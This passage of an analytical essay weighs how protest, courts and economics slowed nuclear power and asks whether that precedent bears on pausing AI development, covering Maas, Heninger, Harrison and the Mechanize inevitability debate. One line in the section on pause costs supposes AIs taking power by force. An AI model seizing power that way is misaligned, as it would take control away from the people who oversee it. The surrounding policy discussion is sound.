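Countries with strong protest did not reliably make large reductions. Kolb measured how closely the ranking of eighteen countries on each factor matched their ranking by size of reduction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The result was 0.34 for the strength of protest, which could be chance, but 0.63 for conflict among the parties and 0.57 for public opposition. Dependence on imported energy made no difference. Kolb concluded that protest worked mainly where politicians were already divided or where courts, federal states and referendums gave opponents a way to influence decisions. He thought countries without a nuclear industry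 gave up their nuclear plans more easily because they had little sunk cost.

His case studies give some direct evidence that politicians responded to the public. In August 1976 the Danish prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from opinion polls how strong the opposition was and declared that Denmark would introduce nuclear power only with broad public support. But in Ireland the electricity company had already paused its plans because demand had stagnated after the oil shock.

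The comparison cannot show whether protest or economics mattered more. Kolb counted a planned reactor as stopped whatever the reason, so one that a company dropped for lack of customers counts the same as one that protesters blocked. His variables also leave out construction costs, interest rates and growth in demand. The high figure for party conflict is partly a result of the scoring, because a country scores 3 when a major party opposes nuclear power, and that opposition is often a step towards stopping it.

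### Whether opinion led or followed

Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact*, asked why the same arguments against nuclear power persuaded the public in some countries and not in others. They counted the protests reported from 1975 to 1989 in one national newspaper in each of four countries. They also compared opinion surveys from 1978 and 1987 across a larger group of countries.

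Chernobyl gave Koopmans and Duyvendak something close to a natural experiment, because the fallout crossed national borders. Protest surged in West Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, the authorities told children to keep off the grass and nobody ate the lettuce, while the French authorities on the other side declared similar lettuce harmless. They thought politics explained the difference in protest. West Germany already had a large campaign against the reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, and some of its politicians already opposed nuclear power.

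They also argued that people turned against nuclear power after a movement had succeeded, and came to accept it where resistance seemed hopeless. In 1978, slightly more French people found the risks unacceptable than found nuclear power worthwhile. By 1987, after the government had built its reactors, more found it worthwhile. In Denmark, which built no reactors, supporters led by 3 points in 1978 and opponents led by 49 points in 1987.

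The argument works for France, but the timing is wrong for Italy. Italian opponents already led by 46 points in 1987, the year before the government abandoned nuclear power. Chernobyl also happened between the two surveys and could have changed opinion even if no movement had succeeded.

Relative to population, protest turnout over the fifteen years was highest in West Germany and Switzerland, where movements had partly succeeded. It was lower in the Netherlands, where they had already blocked new plants, and lowest in France, where they had lost. People can stop protesting after either victory or defeat, which may help explain why Kolb found only a weak link between the strength of protest and its results.

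### Following protest year by year

Marco Giugni looked for better evidence of cause and effect by tracking protest, public opinion and policy in the United States, Italy and Switzerland each year from 1975 to 1995. Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, summarise the results and reanalyse the data. In the United States, antinuclear protest had no detectable effect on its own, but there was some sign of an effect when it coincided with favourable public opinion. Protest had an effect on its own in Italy, and no effect appeared in Switzerland.

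The weak American result may be due more to how Giugni measured nuclear policy than to the movement itself. He used the amount of nuclear electricity produced. Cancelling a reactor affects that figure only years later, when the reactor would have started producing electricity, and in the meantime plants begun earlier come into service. American nuclear output more than doubled in the 1980s, although companies had stopped ordering reactors. The reanalysis looked for changes five years after a period of protest, but American plants were more than seven years behind schedule.

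The Swiss data suggest a similar problem. Giugni and Yamasaki recorded no change in policy after the 1986 protests but recorded one after the quiet years of 1988 and 1989. That change may well reflect the 1990 moratorium, which opponents had proposed in response to Chernobyl.

Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that antinuclear protest increased after American companies cancelled a reactor, because the victory encouraged activists to stay mobilised. When a study finds protests and cancellations in the same years, the protests may therefore be a result of the cancellations rather than their cause.

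### What happened to costs and orders

US reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts. It attributes the increases to ever stricter safety rules, especially rules that changed while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists intended this or whether the regulator had no incentive to get plants built.

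Growth in demand for electricity also slowed. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year before the oil shock, so companies had to double their capacity every decade. Growth then dropped to less than half that rate. Borrowing became expensive too, and in December 1980 the interest rate that American banks charged their best customers passed 21 percent. Companies eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered after 1973. Many had been ordered years before the Three Mile Island accident, when voters were still backing nuclear power by wide margins in state referendums.

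Costs remained high long after the mass protests ended. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only American reactors started since 1978 that have been finished. They met little public resistance and had federal loan guarantees, but they were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

Other countries' costs rose less. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published inflation-adjusted figures in 2012. Fessenheim, France's oldest large plant, had cost 1.07 million euros per megawatt, and Chooz, one of the newest, had cost 2.06 million. Civaux, which has the same design as Chooz, cost only 1.37 million. So French costs at most doubled over about twenty years. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler, who did not have the audited figures, had earlier estimated a much steeper rise.

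South Korea is the main exception to the rising trend. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and two colleagues published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that South Korea's had fallen. They concluded that nothing in the technology forces costs up. Critics replied that the study's figures left out interest and that no outsider had audited the South Korean numbers. A 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts is another reason to be cautious about South Korea's low costs.

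The difference is large enough to decide whether a reactor pays. AI Impacts starts from a cost of 150 dollars per megawatt-hour for a new American reactor, of which construction makes up 80 percent, and supposes that construction cost a quarter as much, as in South Korea:

150 × 0.20 + (150 × 0.80) ÷ 4 = 60 dollars per megawatt-hour

At 60 dollars, the reactor would be cheaper than coal and within the range for gas. Reactors were therefore not inherently uneconomic. But the comparison does not show how much of the cost gap protest caused, because South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly under strong state direction.

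Britain offers better evidence that a programme could shrink without much protest. In 1974 it planned to get 43 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, and in 1988 it got 19 percent, according to figures that Koopmans and Duyvendak use. They accept that the weak British movement had little to do with this and the industry's own problems caused many of the delays. Yet Kolb's table lists Britain's reduction as zero. The two measures differ so much that any ranking of countries by their movements' success depends heavily on which plan the researcher starts from.

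### How protest becomes a cost

Protest and cost are linked causes if protesters make reactors more expensive. West Germany shows how this can happen. In 1976 parliament amended the nuclear law to require every precaution that science and technology made possible. The wording was vague, so judges had to decide what it meant for each plant. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (Boyle 1998) found considerable antinuclear litigation in the United States, West Germany and France during the 1970s, but the German courts gave opponents far more scope to challenge reactors than the French ones did.

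German opponents rarely won for good. As Kitschelt pointed out in 1986, no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But Kolb describes three ways in which losing lawsuits still raised costs:

1. Courts sometimes halted construction while they considered a case.
2. Officials took longer over permits, because they tried to answer every objection that a court might later accept.
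3. Together with other protest, lawsuits led to stricter safety requirements. Kolb cites an American study of 1981 which found that tighter standards had doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work.

He also cites a German estimate from the same year that nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements. Protest probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since engineers were also discovering real faults as reactors became larger, and regulators would have tightened some rules anyway.

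Delay does the most harm when interest rates are high. Suppose a reactor costs 1 billion dollars before interest and the builder spends the money evenly over the construction period. The table shows what the builder owes on the day the plant opens.

| Construction time | At 5% interest | At 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.13 billion | $1.28 billion |
| 12 years | $1.36 billion | $1.87 billion |

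Higher interest alone adds 0.15 billion, and a seven-year delay alone adds 0.23 billion. Together they add 0.74 billion, almost twice the sum of the two. The extra 0.36 billion arises only when both occur, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Opponents who delayed a plant by seven years in 1980 did far more damage to its finances than they would have in 1965.

Delay also gave companies time to discover that they did not need the plant. If electricity demand had kept doubling every decade, a reactor delayed by five years would still have had customers. When growth slowed, some delayed plants no longer seemed worth finishing, while those built without delay were already running.

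For this reason Kolb rejects the view that American companies gave up reactors on purely economic grounds. He agrees that cost drove their decisions, but says the costs came partly from politics. His reply is fair, since protest could turn a marginal project into a losing one, but the more marginal the project was to begin with, the less the public gave up by stopping it.

### Why France kept building

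France is the strongest counterexample to the idea that strong protest is enough to stop reactors. About 15,000 people rallied against a planned nuclear plant there in 1971, four years before activists from Alsace helped to occupy the Wyhl site in Germany. In the late 1970s France had the largest antinuclear protests in Europe. Yet Kolb finds that the protests did not reduce the French nuclear programme overall.

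The French antinuclear movement began to decline in July 1977, when a demonstration of between 40,000 and 60,000 people at Creys-Malville, the site of the Superphénix reactor, ended in violent clashes with the police. The movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered.

French opponents had few other ways to slow construction. Between 1975 and 1981 they sued over more than fourteen planned plants and almost always lost. France had no nuclear energy law that set out safety principles, so opponents could usually challenge only procedural mistakes. One court did rule for them, but a higher court overturned the decision within months.

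The Socialists were the nuclear opponents' best hope, but the party was divided and argued more about who should own and profit from the industry than about whether France should have one. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, his government cancelled the planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance had been strongest, but kept almost all the rest of the nuclear programme. It also allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but regional authorities could overrule them.

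French protesters stopped the plant at Plogoff, but they could not stop the national nuclear programme because the government, the state electricity company and most politicians wanted it. Opponents also had no court or coalition partner with the power to delay it.

France is also a difficult case for a purely economic explanation. It faced the same oil shock, high interest rates and slowdown in demand as its neighbours, but the state carried the financial risk and kept building. The government made small cuts in 1981, mainly because it feared having too much capacity. Excess capacity later did halt new construction, and France began no reactors between 1991 and 2007, long after the mass protests had ended.

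### What finished plants can show

Rising construction costs can explain why a company never starts building a reactor, or abandons one halfway, but not why a finished one stays shut, because by then the money has already been spent. The finished plant at Zwentendorf is therefore the clearest test. Its owners thought it valuable enough to keep it ready to operate for more than six years after the vote.

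Kolb calls the Austrian result something of an accident, and the margin was small enough for luck to have decided it. But luck in a referendum is still a political cause, and it is no evidence that the reactor would have stayed shut for economic reasons.

The same test works for Barsebäck and the German reactors, which were running when politicians closed them and whose owners fought the closures in court. Oskarshamn, Ringhals and Rancho Seco are weaker cases, because poor economics helped to close them. Finished plants therefore show that the public and politicians sometimes stopped reactors worth running, but not how many of the far more numerous unfinished reactors would have been worth building.

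Economics best explains the timing of the decline in reactor orders. Orders dried up in several countries within about a decade, including Britain, where protest was weak, and a slowdown in demand affected all of them. Politics better explains the differences between countries. France, Austria and Denmark all faced the same oil shock, but France built its programme while Austria and Denmark got no nuclear electricity from theirs. In Kolb's table, the six countries whose parties were mostly united behind nuclear power lost at most a fifth of their programmes, while six of the eight with divided parties lost a third or more.

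Better evidence would come from comparing plants within one country, where companies faced similar interest rates and demand. If protest mattered, plants that met strong local opposition should have taken longer to build and been cancelled more often than plants of the same design, age and owner that did not. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that opponents chose plants that were already in trouble. They could also compare reactors with coal-fired plants ordered in the same years. Slower growth in demand and expensive credit hurt both, so if companies cancelled a much larger share of their reactors, something specific to nuclear power must explain the difference. To find out how much of the difference protest caused, researchers would still need to separate safety rules that followed lawsuits or political pressure from those that followed the discovery of a fault.

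## The argument that AI is too valuable to stop, 2022 to 2026

The argument over whether anyone could stop AI began with historical precedents. From 2022, several researchers collected examples of technologies that people had delayed or given up, and nuclear power became a leading commercial case. Their opponents came to accept this case but argued that it did not apply to AI because countries could replace reactors with other power stations.

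### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveyed past cases of technological restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), published less than four months before ChatGPT's release. Some cases were delays. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. In other cases, governments dropped a technology altogether. They abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a planned computer network that might have become an early internet.

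Maas thought that people underestimate how often states turn down promising technologies. The weapons that armies used are better remembered than designs that nobody built. Later observers also tend to assume that a rejected technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. He admitted that cost or doubts about feasibility explained some of his cases. Treaties, reputation, public pressure or concern about risks decided only a few.

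Maas's list shows that people sometimes turn down a promising technology. It doesn't show how often, because he looked for cases of restraint and did not count failed attempts. Most of his examples were weapons or state projects, which a government could end by withdrawing its own money. Nuclear power is a better test of restraint under commercial pressure, because companies had paying customers for the electricity.

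Maas did not expect AI to be easy to restrain. He thought restraint had been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing meanwhile, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. A reactor meets the first condition because it earns nothing until it opens, but AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. The two technologies differ less in how much the public dislikes them than they did in 2022. In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area and 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant, according to a Gallup survey reported by Platformer.

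### What it cost to resist nuclear power

In an AI Impacts case study of March 2023, Jeffrey Heninger tried to measure what countries had given up. He was looking for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm that would fall mainly on others.

He estimated the direct loss to the United States by assuming that, under different regulation, new reactors could produce electricity for 20 dollars per megawatt-hour less than coal, and that they replaced coal for a fifth of the country's supply:

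4 billion megawatt-hours × 0.20 × 20 dollars = 16 billion dollars a year

Replacing that much coal would also prevent about $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. For Germany, Heninger used the early results of Jarvis and colleagues. For Italy, he converted the 50 billion euro loss claimed by a pro-nuclear government into 1.8 billion a year. That is probably too high. A more plausible loss is 9 to 23 billion over twenty years, or about 0.5 to 1.2 billion a year.

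Only part of these losses gave companies a reason to build reactors, because no company could have charged the public for cleaner air or a cooler climate. The commercial part of the American estimate is at most 16 billion dollars a year, about 4 percent of what Americans spent on electricity. Heninger thought the direct saving would have been marginal if the reactors had replaced gas instead of coal.

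AI companies expect far more. Amodei wrote of trillions of dollars a year, and even $1 trillion is about sixty times $16 billion. The American case is therefore weak evidence about whether a public can stop a technology that promises very large profits. Austria and Germany provide better evidence, because owners there fought to keep finished reactors.

### Suleyman's book and Harrison's reply

Later in 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in his book *The Coming Wave* that nobody could hold AI back for long and that "proliferation is the default". He compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which spread through the whole economy and lead to many further inventions. According to Suleyman, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out foreigners for almost 300 years and imperial China refused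 British machines, but all three eventually had to adopt what they had kept out.

Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in protests against AI, replied in October 2023. He accepted that very useful technologies probably spread in the long run, but asked how long that would take. By Suleyman's own account, the Ottomans went without the printing press for nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Harrison suggested that a much shorter pause in AI development might be enough to make it safe.

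Harrison also thought Suleyman had chosen the wrong comparison. Individual inventors developed the telephone and the early car engine, whereas a handful of rich companies are developing AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. To judge whether protest could slow AI, he looked for technologies with similar commercial and political forces behind them that people had opposed for similar reasons. He then estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each decision to restrain them.

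| Decision | Effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, an American test of ways to cool the Earth | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British test | 10–30 |
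| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |

Each figure is the probability of the decision with protests minus the probability without them. If Germany had a 50 percent chance of closing its reactors without protests and a 70 percent chance with them, the effect was 20 percentage points. Harrison at first subtracted the probability without protests from 100 percent. He corrected the method after a reader pointed out that an event was not certain beforehand just because it later happened.

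The estimates are rough because Harrison spent only a few hours reading about each case. He wrote that Italy had never introduced nuclear power, although it once had four nuclear plants. He also said that the German extension of 2010 offered the owners about 73 billion euros in extra profit, more than the 24 to 57 billion that the prices in the 2021 settlement imply.

It is also unclear which German protests he imagined not happening. If he meant only the marches after Fukushima, an effect of 10 to 30 points is reasonable, because the SPD and the Greens already wanted to close the reactors and Merkel feared losing state elections. But all the protests since Wyhl together probably had a much larger effect, because without them Germany might have had no Green party in government and no closure law in 2002.

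Two of the cases near the top of the table, Britain's climate policy and a small university experiment called SCoPEx, cost companies little at the time. The decision on genetically modified crops is a stronger precedent, since large companies expected to profit from the crops and no disaster had turned the public against them. Harrison thought this might be the best comparison with AI. The comparison is limited, though, because European farmers could still plant ordinary seed.

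One reader objected that none of the industries in Harrison's cases could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, as AI companies might. Harrison replied that actual spending matters more than potential spending, and that AI lobbying was still modest. He agreed that AI might matter more to governments than his other examples did. He had already noted in his discussion of CFCs that the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits because it could sell replacements, but he saw no obvious substitute for the most capable AI models. Two years later, the best-known case against the nuclear precedent also rested on the lack of a substitute for AI.

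### The case for inevitability

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil published *The future of AI is already written* in October 2025. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to join them. Their argument still deserves an answer because it explains the nuclear cases better than Suleyman's does.

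Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish developed irrigation, money, bureaucracies and standing armies without contact. They infer that a technology soon appears once people have the knowledge and materials to make it, and that if one inventor refuses, another will do the work.

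They propose nuclear weapons as a better comparison than nuclear power, which other fuels can replace, because nothing else is nearly as powerful as the weapons and many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also mention Britain's attempt to stop exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated. American efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

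Human cloning is the hardest case for them to explain, because no country has developed it. They reply that even mature cloning technology would take decades or centuries to give anyone an important advantage, whereas they expect AI to do so much faster. They argue that because a machine could in principle do any task, a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind the rest.

The simultaneous inventions show that one inventor's refusal makes little difference, but not that a law binding every inventor would fail, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Engineers in several countries also learned to build power reactors at around the same time, but Austrians kept their own reactor shut.

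### The replies of 2025

The first replies came within weeks. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025) compared the essay to the doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI systems meant to work on behalf of individual people.

He disputed the claim that separate societies always find the same solutions. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. He also noticed that Barnett and colleagues begin by writing as if every technology appears once it is possible, but by the time they reach nuclear power, they claim this only for technologies that give a decisive advantage.

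Drago's best point is that people can create a substitute on purpose. For decades, solar and wind power were too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidised them, companies learned to make them cheaply, and they now compete on price. He exaggerates their success in writing that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, since the worldwide share in 2025 was nearer a third. But the example shows that whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on earlier political choices.

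On LessWrong, an internet forum where many people worried about AI discuss it, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the essay ignored the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. A critic answered that this might take centuries, whereas AI could transform the world within decades. Others looked for counterexamples. One pointed out that the world has fewer nuclear warheads than during the Cold War, and that countries have refrained from using them. Another recalled that China kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries, although foreigners had strong reasons to want the secret.

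Neither example refutes the restricted claim. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons, so the world has reduced them without giving them up. China used silk technology all along and wanted to keep the profits for itself. The silk monopoly does show that a government can prevent others from getting a valuable technology for a long time.

Other critics emphasised chance. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. They argued that if so much can depend on one person, nobody can say the future is fixed. *Human Agency at Stake*, a response on the same forum, objected that this came close to treating history as the work of a few strong-willed individuals. Chance mattered at Zwentendorf, where 15,035 voters could have reversed the result. But the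 restricted claim is about whether anyone anywhere will develop a technology, and a chance result in one country does not stop other countries from developing it.

### The restricted claim as an argument

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Humanity never permanently forgoes a technology that has no close substitute and gives its users a quick, overwhelming advantage.
2. AI that can do any job will be such a technology.
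3. Humanity will therefore not permanently forgo AI that can do any job.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. This does not mean an AI pause would fail or be pointless, unless a delay is also impossible or worthless.

### How close the substitutes for reactors were

AI Impacts reproduces Lazard's estimates of the cost of electricity from new power plants in the United States. A megawatt-hour costs 44 to 73 dollars from a gas plant, 65 to 159 from a coal plant, and at least 129 from a reactor. Gas was therefore cheaper than a reactor that nobody had started building, which made it more than a close substitute at about the same cost.

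For a reactor that was already running, the explanation works less well. Its electricity cost about 29 dollars per megawatt-hour:

44 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.5

159 ÷ 29 ≈ 5.5

By these estimates, replacement power cost 1.5 to 5.5 times as much as nuclear power. A country with idle coal plants would have paid less because it did not have to build new ones. Sweden still closed Barsebäck, and Germany closed 17 reactors, when the alternatives were clearly more expensive. Germany also kept to its decision during the gas crisis, when the price of the main alternatives rose sharply. The public will sometimes give up a technology even when the substitute is noticeably worse.

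Electricity is a small part of the economy. Germany's nuclear phase-out cost an estimated 3 to 8 billion euros a year, about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of national output. No nuclear case shows what a public would do if refusing a technology cost it several percent of its income every year.

### Whether anything could refute the claim

Drago called the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. He argued that whenever people give up a technology, the position's defenders can say it was never decisively important, judging its usefulness only after they know what happened to it. Maas had described the same habit three years earlier.

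Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s, and no ally had promised to defend it, but it formally gave up the programme in 1968. A defender of the restricted claim can reply that a few Swedish bombs would have deterred nobody and might have drawn the country into a war, as many Swedes thought at the time. That may well be true, but if nuclear weapons would not have given Sweden an overwhelming advantage, it is harder to use them as the standard example of a technology that nobody can refuse.

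The charge is less fair for cloning. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that a country could gain enormously by cloning great mathematicians, but it would have to wait more than twenty years for the clones to grow up and do their work. Cloning does not meet the condition set by Barnett and colleagues, which can be applied without knowing the outcome.

The word "permanently" is a bigger problem, because no observation can refute a claim with no time limit. Any technology that people have given up could come back later. Italy gave up nuclear power for 36 years and then passed a law to prepare for new reactors. If that was only a delay, then so is Austria's 48-year refusal, because Austria might still reverse it. The claim becomes testable if its defenders name a period, such as fifty years, and say in advance how large an advantage they consider overwhelming and how expensive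 a substitute can be and still count as close.

Stated that way, the claim might well be true. Nobody in this exchange named a technology that every capable country left alone for fifty years even though it had a fast, enormous payoff and no substitute. But there have been few such technologies, so the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for a law of history.

### What could replace AI

The premise that AI will have no close substitute is about systems that can do any job. Today's AI has substitutes, because people did the same work without it a few years ago and most of them still could. Barnett and colleagues rely on the same substitution when they expect AI to be valuable because it will replace human labour. People could therefore do the work instead of AI, at a higher price.

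The comparison depends on how much more the substitute costs. If a person charges 100 euros for a job that an AI system does for 50, the substitute costs twice as much, an increase within the range the public accepted when closing reactors. But if the system does it for one euro, the substitute costs a hundred times as much, and replacing a reactor never raised costs by that much.

AI could also affect much more of the economy than reactors did. Suppose that wages make up 60 percent of a country's output and that AI halves the cost of a tenth of the work:

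0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3 percent of output

That is ten times the highest cost estimate for the German phase-out, even though AI would be doing only a tenth of the work. Refusing AI could therefore become more expensive than any decision about reactors before AI can automate everything.

People could keep using existing models during a pause, so they would not have to give up all of this. The current model would be the closest substitute for the next one, and they would lose only the difference between the two, which would be small at first and grow every year that better models would have appeared.

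Drago hoped that AI designed to help workers could substitute for AI designed to replace them. He also proposed systems that are superhuman in one narrow field, such as biology, but not general. In October 2025 he could say that tools which assist people were more useful than agents, which act on their own, and that even the most optimistic forecasters expected agents to stumble that year. This argument is much weaker now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narrow systems may still be close substitutes for general ones in some fields, but Drago admits that nobody can know until people build them.

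### Delay and permanent refusal

Many supporters of an AI pause would be satisfied with the delay that Barnett and colleagues consider possible. *Deconfusing Pauses*, an essay about what people mean by "pause", distinguishes slowing AI, which gives time to make it safe or prepare laws, from a moratorium that aims to prevent it for the long term. The restricted claim, even if true, is an argument only against long-term prevention.

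*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a writer who mostly agrees that technology shapes society, argues for delay. Barnett and colleagues had compared humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor, but the reply points out that water can stay frozen on a mountain for more than a million years. It also argues that the route matters even when the destination is fixed. Britain was bound to lose its empire, for example, but Canada became independent peacefully, whereas hundreds of thousands of people died when India did.

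In 2023, Barnett himself thought a long delay quite likely, giving a probability of 10 to 50 percent that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He feared that governments would keep extending a temporary pause because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. This does not contradict what he and his colleagues wrote in 2025, since even a pause of several decades is not permanent.

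The nuclear stops in Austria and Italy lasted longer than most supporters of an AI pause say they need. But after 36 years without a working reactor, Italy still has no permanent store for its nuclear waste. An AI pause would likewise achieve little if companies and governments stopped paying for safety research once the danger seemed less urgent.

A pause in AI would also be harder to maintain than a ban on reactors, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Barnett noted in 2023 that its price had halved every two to three years since 1945. Suppose an international agreement made chips ten times as expensive. A little over three halvings would cancel the increase:

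3.3 × 2 to 3 years ≈ 7 to 10 years

Better methods would lower the cost of training a model further. Small groups might eventually train models that only large companies can train now, whereas nobody can build a power reactor unnoticed. Barnett concluded that stopping AI for more than a few decades might require a worldwide police state. Heninger disagreed, and thought ordinary regulation could work for decades. He expected progress in computing methods to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talented people moved to other industries. Most of the worldwide pauses he knew of had lasted about fifty years, so he admitted that they were poor evidence about a pause of a thousand years.

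Cheaper computing also creates a problem when a pause ends. If the price of computing kept halving every two to three years during a ten-year pause, a company could buy 10 to 32 times as much computing for the same money at the end. It might then make years' worth of progress in a few months, even though the pause was meant to give people time to adapt. Governments could reduce this danger by also limiting chip production, or by lifting the pause in stages.

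By late 2026 some leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for slower development. *AI apocalypse now?* (Muldowney, 2026) reports that Amodei did so after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September set off a public debate about the dangers of AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. Some critics suspect that the companies want to shape regulation in their own favour. Whatever their motives, these leaders no longer treat the present pace as unchangeable. Calling for slower development does not make them supporters of permanent refusal, and each company has a reason to wait until its rivals agree to slow down too.

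### Whether the opponents of nuclear power were wrong

Some people object to the nuclear precedent because they think opposing nuclear power was a terrible mistake. The American magazine Reason warns that AI could go the way of nuclear power. It says the movement of the 1970s "effectively destroyed" nuclear power in the United States and that many people now regret the loss. That overstates what protest achieved, because slower growth in demand and high interest rates also stopped orders, and reactors still supply about a fifth of American electricity. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) makes the more careful claim that protest played a role in slowing nuclear power.

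There is good reason to think some of the closures were mistakes, mainly because of the deaths from coal pollution in Germany. AI Impacts concludes that the public can react decisively to an accident but that the reaction is "not always well considered".

Even if closing the reactors was a mistake, people were still able to decide to do it. If anything, the objection weakens the claim that a technology can be too valuable to stop, because the more the reactors were worth, the more the public showed it was willing to give up. A critic who thinks the closures wasted billions of euros can't also say that reactors were worth too little to count as a precedent.

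The objection does bear on whether people should imitate the antinuclear movement. A pro-nuclear reader of Harrison's essay suggested learning from the movement's methods without sharing its aims. That is harder than it sounds, because some of those methods may have contributed to its mistakes. A campaign that stirs up fear of rare disasters can succeed without its organizers considering what will replace the technology it stops. People who want to pause AI would have to consider what harm a pause might do.

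Barnett thinks stopping AI would do enormous harm. He wrote in the discussion Kulveit opened that faster AI development could save billions of lives through medical advances. *Water Above the Ocean* also counts the people who would die if self-driving cars arrived later, though its author still wants society to have time to prepare.

A rough calculation shows how the two risks compare. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year pause delayed advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, and count only the 8.2 billion or so people alive today:

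6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 percent

The pause would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI could have prevented every death that year, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Both thresholds are small compared with the risks many AI researchers consider possible. Barnett does not think a pause would meaningfully reduce the danger of AIs taking power by force. If he is right, a pause would not meet even a low threshold.

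## What voters can reach in AI, compared with nuclear power

Austrians could stop Zwentendorf, a reactor that was completed but never ran, because the whole project stood on one site and could not be moved. AI depends on data centres, chips and a few companies, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Voters can reach some of these parts of AI much more easily than others.

### The money at stake

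By the end of 1978 Zwentendorf's owners had tied up about 8.5 billion schillings in the plant. That was 1 percent of Austria's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year, which was then about 840 billion. The final cost was higher:

14 billion ÷ 840 billion ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percent of GDP

This slightly overstates the burden, because the owners spent the last few billion in the 1980s, when Austria's GDP had grown.

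Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about 740 billion dollars in 2026, according to figures that Fortune published in October. The GDP of the United States is about 32 trillion:

740 billion ÷ 32,000 billion ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percent of GDP

The two similar percentages measure different things. Austria's is the one-off total for a single plant that took about six and a half years to build, while the American figure is one year's spending, which the companies will repeat for as long as they expect it to be profitable. Zwentendorf's owners spent roughly 1.3 billion schillings a year, or 0.2 percent of Austria's average GDP during construction. Relative to GDP, the four companies are investing more than ten times as much each year. The comparison is rough because the companies' total includes building abroad and some spending on things other than AI, but leaves out every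 other company that builds data centres.

Neither percentage measures what a stop would cost, because money already spent is a sunk cost and money planned for next year is not lost if it goes unspent. Zwentendorf could only generate electricity, whereas a data centre built to train new models can also run existing ones during an AI pause.

The spending is a better guide to how much the companies expect to earn, and so to how hard they would resist. To earn a 10 percent return on one year's investment, the four companies would need 74 billion dollars in annual profit. That is more than four times the 16 billion a year that AI Impacts estimated Americans could have saved with cheaper reactors.

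### What stays in place and what can be copied

Reactors are unusually easy for a government to control because they cannot move and they need a licence. In Austria, the public also owned most of the companies behind the plant, and a law of a few lines was enough to keep it shut.

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Its owner can run it in any suitable data centre and sell access over the internet. If Austria banned AI companies, Austrians could still use a model running in Ireland or Virginia unless their government also blocked the connection. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because their developers publish the file for anyone to download. Voters could later forbid businesses to use such a model, and large employers would probably obey, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

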